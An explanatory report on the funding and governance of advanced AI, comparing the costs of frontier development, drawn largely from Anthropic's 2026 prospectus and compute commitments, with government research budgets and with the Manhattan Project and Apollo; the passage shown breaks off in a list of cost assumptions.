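# Who can fund and govern advanced AI: governments, sovereign wealth funds and concentrated private capital

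## What does it mean to fund or govern the development of advanced AI?

The leading companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), much of it on specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Few organisations can afford to spend that much. The question of who funds advanced AI covers both which governments, state investment funds, companies and foundations can pay for it and which of them do. Governing it means deciding what gets built, when the public gets access to it and under what rules. People often assume that whoever pays is in charge, which is sometimes true.

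People disagree about who will pay for AI development as costs grow. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, describes two camps. One holds that world-changing productivity gains and a large first-mover advantage are within reach if governments pool national and global resources. The other thinks the private sector may well raise the money without governments. Both positions are about funding, and neither settles who would control the resulting AI.

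### Frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing data, whereas older systems did one. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or public body that trains it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by what models can do, and deliberately sets no threshold for model size or compute. Compute means the chips and data centres behind a model, or the amount of calculation they perform.

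If the frontier is defined by rank, it moves over time, and the price of reaching it moves too. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer, or FLOP) to train it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a developer whose largest run was exactly at California's threshold would need about sixteen times as much compute two years later to keep its rank.

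Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AGI as hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, require only that it match the median person on most such tasks. They add that the first system to meet this definition will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are.

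Superintelligence lies well beyond that. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

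Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as points on a continuum. They use a theoretical measure called the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real system, but on this scale there is no natural step between AGI and superintelligence. An investor who funds AGI may therefore also be funding the early development of superintelligence.

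"Enhanced intelligence" has no settled definition. Here it covers AI that matches people in most cognitive work as well as AI that exceeds them. Distinguishing it from frontier AI matters when estimating costs, because frontier systems exist and one can at least try to add up what they cost, while any price for superintelligence is an extrapolation.

### The entities that could pay

Governments raise money by taxing and borrowing. They can spend it on AI by giving grants to universities, contracting with companies or running their own laboratories.

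A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually built from oil income or trade surpluses. Norway's oil fund is the best-known example. An international working group of these funds (IWG) wrote their official definition in the *Santiago Principles* (2008). *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?*, published by their present association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), reduces that definition to three features: a central or regional government owns the fund, its investments include foreign financial assets, and it invests for financial objectives. The definition excludes public pension funds, because their money ultimately belongs to the policyholders, and it also excludes central bank reserves. A list of "state money" that includes all of these will therefore be much larger than a list of sovereign wealth funds.

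Large technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, earn most of their revenue from other businesses and can use it to fund AI. Specialised developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly work on AI and rely on outside investors to cover costs that their sales do not. Foundations hold money for a stated purpose and have no shareholders. They provide the least money of the funders listed, though OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations.

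Companies came to dominate the development of advanced AI because training became too expensive for everyone else. Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) reported a finding by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that rising training costs had made it hard for universities and governments to keep up with industry. Training Google's Gemini Ultra, HAI's example, took an estimated $191 million worth of compute. The gap has since become almost total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, while universities alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. These figures come from a dataset hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI, and they count models, so a cheap model counts as much as an expensive one. If anything, they understate the corporate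 share of spending, since the models trained with the most compute also come from industry.

### Why the headline figures do not compare

The headline figures usually given for governments, sovereign wealth funds and concentrated private capital can't be compared directly to see which is biggest. Some are flows, meaning money that moves during a year, and others are stocks, meaning the value of what someone holds on a given day.

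A government research budget is a flow of money. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, sets the rules for counting it. The count includes every field of research from engineering to the arts, as well as research that the state finances elsewhere, at universities, in companies and abroad. Most of the money is already committed to existing programmes before the year starts, so a minister could redirect far less than the total to AI.

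In other ways, the research budget understates what a state can do. The OECD rules leave out purchases of shares because the government receives a financial asset in return. A government that bought $10 billion of shares in an AI developer would therefore report no increase in its research budget. The budget also omits research that state-owned companies pay for from their own revenue. Two countries' research budgets may also not be comparable, because some countries report the spending they have authorised and others report what they have paid out.

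The size of a sovereign wealth fund is usually given as assets under management, the total value of everything the fund holds at a given time. The usual figure for a large company is market value, which is the number of shares multiplied by the latest share price. No one holds that sum in cash. A company with a high share price can raise cash by selling new shares, but each sale reduces the portion that existing owners hold, and a sale anywhere near the size of the whole company would push the price down.

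Capital expenditure is also a flow, the money a company has actually spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Of the four figures, it comes closest to the cost of building AI, but it includes warehouses and offices and omits salaries and electricity. When a developer rents compute from a cloud company, the data centre appears in the cloud company's capital expenditure and the rent appears in the developer's running costs, so adding the two counts the same chips twice.

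Suppose a fund holds $1 trillion and its rules let it put 3% of its holdings into new purchases each year. It can commit $30 billion a year across every industry and country. A company that spends $50 billion a year on data centres outspends it, even though the fund's holdings are twenty times that amount. The fund could match the company for twenty years by selling everything it holds, but it would then have nothing left.

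Published comparisons have the same problem. Stanford HAI compares about $20.4 billion of American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 alone. The private figure is 14 times the public total and 168 times the public yearly average of $1.7 billion. Neither ratio is right, because the first compares one year with twelve and the second assumes level public spending. British spending, at least, has varied widely. The United Kingdom committed $454.4 million in 2024, more than three times its own yearly average for the period. The first ratio is still useful as a lower limit, since private investment in 2025 would have been 14 times as large even if the United States had paid out all twelve years' money in a single year. That limit applies only to contracts and grants, which leave out other public spending such as the government's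 own staff.

The division between public and private funding can also mislead. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, a small fraction of the American figure. But Quartz, in its account of the same Stanford report, notes that this greatly understates Chinese spending, because government guidance funds, which are state-backed and invest in favoured industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. That total covers a quarter of a century, so it cannot simply be added to the private figure for one year, but leaving it out would be more misleading.

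### Four powers over a technology

Funding AI means paying for its development, and governing it means deciding what developers do, from inside or outside the company. Ownership may or may not give funders the power to govern. The development of a new medicine in the United States shows how separate funding, ownership and governance can be.

| Power | What its holder can do | Who holds it for a new medicine |
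|---|---|---|
| Paying | Supply money or withhold it | The National Institutes of Health, a government agency, for much of the early research; investors and the drug company for most of the later trials |
| Owning | Claim the profits and sell the stake | The drug company's shareholders |
| Deciding inside the company | Choose what to develop and when to stop | The company's directors and managers |
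| Permitting or forbidding from outside | Set conditions, refuse approval, impose penalties | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

Taxpayers who financed the early research behind a medicine do not thereby own any part of the company that develops it. A pension saver may own a small share of that company without ever hearing of the medicine. The FDA can veto the sale of a medicine it did not fund, but it cannot make a company develop an antibiotic that the company's managers expect to lose money on.

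A funder has the most influence before it hands over the money, when it can still attach conditions, and much less once the recipient has spent it. How much influence remains depends on the form of the payment. The OECD's rules for counting research money separate the main forms. With a grant, a government can finance an AI developer's research without asking for any significant rights over the results. With a research contract, it may secure such rights, though not always exclusive ones. With shares, it gets a claim on future profits.

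Shareholders usually influence a company's decisions by voting, but a company can issue separate classes of shares that give some owners far more votes than others. Some owners do not seek influence. The IFSWF definition of a sovereign wealth fund requires it to invest for financial objectives, and a fund can meet the full definition while letting the company's managers make every decision about what to train.

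Outside power does not depend on money. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations applies to a model whether or not the state helped fund it. Of the five entities, only a government could hold all four powers over the same developer, since it can finance the company, buy its shares, appoint its directors and write the law that binds it. A company, a fund or a foundation can hold at most three, because none of them can legislate.

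## What does it cost to build AI at the frontier?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, gives these figures. They are more reliable than most because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, a detailed account of its business and finances, before first selling shares to the public in November 2026. Most other estimates of frontier AI costs are reconstructions by outsiders.

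### What a developer pays for

A frontier developer spends money on chips, on the buildings and electricity to run them, and on staff. It uses these for experiments, for the final training runs that produce finished models, and for running those models to answer customers' requests. Both lists cover the same spending, so adding them together would count it twice.

Compute is the largest expense. In 2025 it accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The remaining $5.3 billion covered staff, marketing, fees to the companies that resell Claude, and all other expenses.

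Anthropic's staff costs can be roughly estimated from its revenue per employee, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $6.6 million over twelve months. Since revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, the company must have had at least 5,000 employees on average. If each cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, staff would cost $5 billion a year, or about an eighth of what Anthropic now spends on compute. Staff used to account for a larger share of costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

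How Anthropic divides its compute between research and customers is harder to tell, because it runs all its chips as one pool and does not publish the division. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked out a split from the accounts:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
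| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's spending on research and training grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers little more than doubled, partly because the company had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to buy. The 2026 split may therefore understate how much customers would use if there were enough compute. Still, about two-thirds of the spending went on making models and using them internally.

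Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to what it costs to build frontier AI. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and these became more valuable when Anthropic's valuation rose. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company, even though none of it was spent on chips or researchers.

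### Why one training run costs far less than staying at the frontier

The most widely quoted cost in AI is probably the $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of owning a cluster of chips large enough to do the work. Many readers mistook it for the cost of building a frontier model.

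Experiments cost so much because researchers cannot predict which design or mixture of training data will produce the best model. They train many smaller models, compare them, and scale up the changes that help. Some larger runs fail, and others produce models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released made up less than half of that $5 billion.

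At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on research and training compute. If it released two flagship models a year and each final training run cost $1 billion, those runs would account for a sixth of that spending. An outsider who counted only one final run would miss more than nine-tenths of the total.

A model also stays at the frontier only briefly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A developer that stopped after one successful training run would have a leading model for some months and then gradually fall behind.

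A developer also can't easily rent chips for a single training run. Anthropic books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When customer demand exceeded its supply in 2026, it bought another $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays on long-term ones. A newcomer that wanted a large cluster at short notice would presumably pay those higher prices for all of it.

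### How fast the cost has grown

Epoch AI based its older cost estimates on hardware. Its researchers estimated the compute in a training run by multiplying either the model's size by the amount of data it processed, or the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the time they did useful work. To estimate the cost, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the purchase price of the chips and their networking by the share of the hardware's useful life that the run used up, then added electricity. They estimated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

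Cost estimates for the same model can differ several-fold depending on the method. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and electricity for Google's Gemini Ultra at about $30 million, while Stanford HAI arrived at $191 million by pricing the compute as if Google had rented it at market rates. Google pays much less than market rates because it designs its own chips. The rental price is a more realistic guide for a government or investment fund deciding whether to enter the field, since neither would have its own chips.

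These estimates are now out of date. They depend on knowing roughly how many chips a developer used and for how long, which the leading companies no longer disclose. Anthropic has not published a training cost for Claude Mythos 5.2, and neither has OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so any precise figure for either is a guess.

Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar rate, with spending rising 17-fold in two years, from $433 million in 2023 to $7.33 billion in 2025, or about 4.1-fold a year. This doesn't show that the cost of training runs is now rising faster than the old trend of 2.4-fold a year, because these figures also cover experiments and serving customers, and Anthropic was a small company in 2023. But they measure the total a funder would have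 to provide each year, not just the cost of a single run.

### The price of one gigawatt

Developers increasingly measure compute by the electrical power it draws. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. His figure is for a data centre filled with Nvidia's products, and a developer using Google's or Amazon's chips might pay less.

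The table converts the middle of his range, $55 billion, into a yearly cost. Apart from Nvidia's share, the numbers are round assumptions: $12 million per megawatt for the building with its power supply and cooling, electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour, and interest at 7%.

| Item | Price at the start | Assumed life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips and networking | $35 billion | 5 years | $7.0 billion |
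| Building, power supply and cooling | $12 billion | 15 years | $0.8 billion |
| Storage, other server parts and equipment | $8 billion | 5 years | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity, running all year | – | – | $0.6 billion |
| Interest on the part not yet paid off | – | – | $2.2 billion |
| Total | $55 billion | | $12.2 billion |

The price in an actual contract is similar. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the cloud company Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. That price also has to cover Oracle's staff, repairs and profit.

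Electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost. But power is hard to obtain quickly, and a developer with $35 billion of idle chips would lose far more by waiting a year for a grid connection than by paying double for electricity. The total depends most on how long the chips are assumed to last. If newer chips make them obsolete after three years, the annual cost of Nvidia's chips alone rises from $7 billion to nearly $12 billion.

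### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to pay

In its final prospectus of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. At the price OpenAI agreed with Oracle, that amount would rent a little over five gigawatts for a year. Anthropic does not disclose how many gigawatts it is getting.

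The larger number covers nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the exact total as $900.9 billion in an amendment filed on 10 November, a few days before the final version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $106 billion a year up to the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year afterwards. The later average is low because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it would need for the 2030s, so that average is a poor guide to what AI will cost then.

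Tom's Hardware compiled the main contracts from the version of the prospectus Anthropic published in October. Broadcom supplies chips that Google designed, SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Nscale and Lambda are specialised cloud companies.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
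| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in a few cases, such as late delivery |
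| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda does not secure its building in time |

These seven contracts add up to $637 billion, so the other $264 billion or so of the November total must come from increases and from contracts that Anthropic had not described in October. None of the seven seems to run beyond the late 2030s, so the commitments for the 2040s are probably long leases on data centres.

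CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September, based on a confidential draft, that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then planned to spend was for commitments it could not cancel or had to pay for even if it did not use the compute. The main exception is its contract with SpaceXAI, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. Either side can end that contract with three months' notice, so Anthropic can cut a large expense quickly if sales disappoint, but it can also lose a large part of its compute just as quickly.

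The $900.9 billion also excludes agreements that fix no dollar amount. According to Mint, Anthropic expects to spend $150 billion to $175 billion under these agreements, mainly on Google's chips and chips from AMD, a rival of Nvidia. That would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why a company would sign such contracts before it knows what it will earn, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, but it may not earn enough to pay for a larger order. He said the company plans around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Investors have to take much of this on trust because only the company sees the forecast.

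Anthropic's contracts require it to spend $70.7 billion on compute in the coming year, less than its recent growth would suggest. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach nearly $100 billion over the following twelve months. Either growth is slowing or Anthropic expects to buy much more on short notice, as it did in 2026. In both cases, the $70.7 billion is closer to a minimum than a forecast. If two-thirds of it again went to research and training, Anthropic would spend about $47 billion in a year on developing models, excluding staff costs.

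OpenAI has postponed its sale of shares, so its plans are known only from announcements and news reports. Its best-known project is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan whose costs OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX expect to share. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in total compute spending by 2030.

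The two OpenAI figures differ by more than their time spans can explain. They probably also measure different things, since an announced partnership may include options that a company never takes up, while a spending target is what it tells investors it plans to pay. The target averages $120 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, close to Anthropic's average of $106 billion, but OpenAI can cut its target, while Anthropic can't cut most of its contracts. Both sums include the cost of serving customers, who are supposed to pay much of the bill.

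### The cost of leading and the cost of following

Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year because researchers find better designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, which let later developers match an old model with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared over 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

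That range matters a great deal to anyone planning to follow. Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold saving each year, and the ends of the range mean savings of 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. A result that took $1 billion of compute would cost the following amounts later, if the price of compute stayed the same:

| Compute needed halves every | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | $552 million | $305 million |
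| 8 months | $354 million | $125 million |
| 5 months | $189 million | $36 million |

A follower with a small budget may save less than the average suggested by the table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few innovations that help large models much more than small ones.

The price of using a model has fallen faster still. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The range is wide partly because the estimates cover everything from easy questions to doctoral-level science, and partly because prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as costs. Single releases bring smaller cuts. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than the model it replaced, through lower prices and better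 efficiency.

These efficiency gains don't make it cheaper to build at the frontier, because the leading developers have them too, and often had them first. A developer that learns to train last year's model for a third of the cost can save the money or spend the same amount on a better model. So far the leaders have built better models and increased their spending.

Open-weight models are the clearest example of following the frontier. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Cottier, You and colleagues, 2024) found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on an index that combines many tests. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them exaggerates how much open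 models caught up, and the 2025 average may not hold for the models of late 2026.

Such comparisons also include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted, and companies use new models internally before releasing them, so these comparisons understate the lag behind the best existing model.

Some followers save money through distillation, which means putting many questions to a leading model and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, and according to Mint, these probably include AI companies training on Claude's answers. That share of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from distillation. Distillation can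 bring a developer close to the frontier for a small part of the original cost, but no further, because it requires a better model to copy.

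## How much could governments pay from their research budgets?

A developer on Anthropic's scale will probably spend around $47 billion on compute for research and training over the coming year. Few governments could pay that much from their research budgets, although the usual figures for national research spending make it look as if more could.

### Two ways to count a country's research

The OECD publishes two main measures of research and development (R&D) funding, which it defines in *Research and development*. Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) are what a government budgets for R&D, whether the work happens at home or abroad. Gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) is what everyone, including companies, universities and foreign investors, spends on R&D inside a country. A French government grant to a laboratory in Geneva therefore counts towards France's GBARD and Switzerland's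 GERD.

Total R&D spending (GERD) is far larger than government research budgets because companies do most research. They carried out 73% of R&D in OECD countries in 2024, according to the OECD (2026). The Korea Times' *Korea's R&D spending up 6% year-on-year in 2025* (2026) reports that companies accounted for 80.5% of South Korea's 2025 total of 139.3 trillion won ($104.1 billion). The South Korean government can tax Samsung or offer it incentives, but it can't spend the company's research budget.

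The American federal government distributes about $200 billion of research money a year, according to IANS's *White House unveils science funding overhaul* (2026). In July 2026 Darío Gil, who runs the government's main AI science programme, compared the programme with the roughly $1 trillion a year that the whole country spends on R&D, according to Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*. The national total suits Gil's purpose because he wants to make all American research more productive, but it is about five times what the federal government has to spend.

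### What each government budgets

The table gives the latest figures for the main research powers, in dollars at market exchange rates. Most are for 2024 or 2025, but Japan's budget figure is for 2023, and India's research figures are for 2020–21, the latest year in its official statistics.

| | All research in the country | Government research budget | Published public spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
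| United States | About $1 trillion | About $200 billion | $1.7 billion a year in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 |
| China | $585 billion | $196 billion | No official total |
| European Union | About $430 billion | $147 billion | About $1.1 billion a year from the EU's own budget |
| Germany | About $150 billion | $52 billion | No comparable total |
| Japan | About $150 billion | About $67 billion | About $8 billion for 2026, including chips |
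| South Korea | $104 billion | About $22 billion | About $7.5 billion for 2026, for all uses |
| United Kingdom | About $90 billion | $27 billion | $0.45 billion in contracts and grants in 2024 |
| India | $17 billion | About $9 billion | $1.25 billion over five years |

The figures in the AI column cover different kinds of spending. South Korea's includes training workers and putting AI into factories and ministries, while the American one covers only contracts and grants, so the column doesn't show that South Korea spends four times as much on AI as the United States.

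EU member governments allocated €130.2 billion for research and development in 2025, or 0.69% of gross domestic product (GDP). The figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, as reported in Portugal Global's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years*. Germany allocated €553.50 per inhabitant, or about €46 billion in total. France, the next-largest member, budgets less than half as much. The EU's own research programme adds roughly €13 billion a year.

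Japan's research budget is 1.6% of GDP, against an OECD average of 0.7%. This is probably partly because its parliament sometimes pays several years' money into research funds at once, so the government could not budget that much every year.

China's figure is the hardest to interpret. State spending on science and technology reached 1.32 trillion yuan in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). Local governments provided two-thirds of it, so the central government directly controls about $66 billion. Unlike GBARD, the Chinese figure includes science and technology spending that the OECD would not count as research, but it leaves out much of what state-owned companies and guidance funds spend. China publishes no total for AI.

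Even with an accurate yuan figure, a comparison with the US would depend on how it was converted to dollars. The OECD found that China's total R&D spending in 2024 was about 102% of the American level after adjusting for what money buys in each country, but about 50% at market exchange rates. The adjusted figure makes sense for salaries, since a researcher in Chengdu costs less than one in California, but less so for AI, where most of the money goes on chips whose price depends much less on local wages.

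At $47 billion a year, one frontier research programme would equal nearly a quarter of the American federal research budget, about nine-tenths of Germany's and more than twice South Korea's. *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that government research budgets across the OECD fell 2.7% after inflation in 2025, the second yearly fall in a row, and that the American budget fell 7.8%. Meanwhile, 60 of the largest corporate investors spent 13.9% more on R&D in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

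### How much could a government redirect?

A government that wanted to fund AI from its research budget would have to take most of the money from something else. Defence normally takes nearly half of the American federal research budget and health about a quarter. That leaves about $55 billion for energy, space, agriculture, basic science and everything else, and a frontier AI programme would use up most of it. Congress could take money from defence research instead, but much of that pays for developing and testing aircraft, missiles and ships that the armed forces' plans already depend on. OECD governments put $107.7 billion into defence research and $87.8 billion into health research in 2023 (OECD, 2025).

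European governments commit their research budgets differently. According to EU Reporter, 35.7% of government research money goes to universities as general funding, which they use to pay staff and run laboratories. Another 7.0% goes to health and 6.1% to space. A government could withdraw the university money, but universities would then have to close departments, including some that train AI researchers.

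The yearly budget cycle also makes it hard for agency heads to make long commitments, because they have to plan without knowing how much funding they will get. Congress had not passed the 2027 budget by late November 2026, almost two months into the financial year, so the Department of Energy (DOE) was running on the previous year's funding until 11 December. Congress can also ignore the president's proposed budget. For 2027 he asked for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of basic science, which had been receiving about $8.8 billion, as Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

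Anthropic, by contrast, has signed compute contracts that run until 2036. US government departments can also sign contracts for several years, but the later years usually have to depend on Congress approving the money. A cloud company that builds a data centre for such a customer risks losing that customer, so it will presumably charge more.

In July 2026 the White House gave agencies with at least $3 billion in research money 90 days to submit plans for shifting research money towards AI, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. If those plans eventually shifted a tenth of all federal research money, which would be a very large change for one budget, they would free $20 billion a year. That is less than half the annual cost of the frontier research programme.

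### Public money outside the research budget

Governments have other ways to pay, and some of them involve larger sums.

Tax relief is the largest form of government support for companies' research. In 2024 it was worth 0.16% of GDP across the OECD, against 0.10% for direct funding of business research, according to the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026). Tax relief makes AI research cheaper for companies that would do it anyway, but the company chooses the project, so a government can't use it to fund a particular model.

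A government can lend more than it can grant from the same budget because it expects most of the money back. In November 2025 the DOE lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for its data centres. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed that a national infrastructure bank offer loans, guarantees and equity for AI infrastructure on a much larger scale. Loans help borrowers who can expect revenue, so they are less useful for a public laboratory that would give its results away.

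Governments also buy AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. At their maximum value, the four contracts together would cover about a week of Anthropic's current compute spending.

Chip subsidies are bigger. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion, mostly for factories. Some of it supports research, including the $874 million that NIST, the government's standards agency, announced for seven companies working on chip technology for AI and other computing. Analysts cited by the SCSP estimate that China has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s. These subsidies support the supply of chips but don't give governments any compute of their own.

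Finally, some states have set up national investment funds. South Korea launched one worth 150 trillion won (about $112 billion) over five years. Half the money comes from government-backed bonds and the rest from private investors. South Korea has earmarked roughly 30 trillion won of it for AI, or about $4.5 billion a year. Some of these national funds buy shares, which may or may not give the public any control.

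These sources can't simply be added to the research budget, because a $1 billion loan may cost the taxpayer only a small part of that, and a fund's headline size often includes private money that the government hopes to attract.

### What an effort like the Manhattan Project or Apollo would buy

Ordinary budgets don't show what a government could raise if it treated AI as a national emergency. The usual comparisons are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

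In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) compared spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American GDP at the time. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8%, some of which went to other missions. Those shares were worth $122 billion and $244 billion in mid-2025, and would be worth $128 billion and $256 billion in an economy of roughly $32 trillion, as in late 2026.

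Past projects look smaller when their costs are adjusted only for inflation than when they are measured as a share of GDP. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the whole Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's money, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. The two measures differ because the economy, after inflation, is roughly ten times as large as it was in 1944. The inflation-adjusted sum is the better guide to what the project bought, but the GDP share better shows how much a country was willing to give up, which is what matters when asking how much a government could pay. NASA's current share shows how far spending falls after such efforts. A Senate draft would give it $24.9 billion for 2027, or about 0.08% of GDP, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies,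 2027*.

Berg and Ho then worked out what $244 billion a year for three years would buy. They assumed that:

- four-fifths of the money goes on hardware
- a dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year
- the chips spend 100 days on one training run, at 40% of their maximum speed
- the developer uses a less precise number format that doubles the speed

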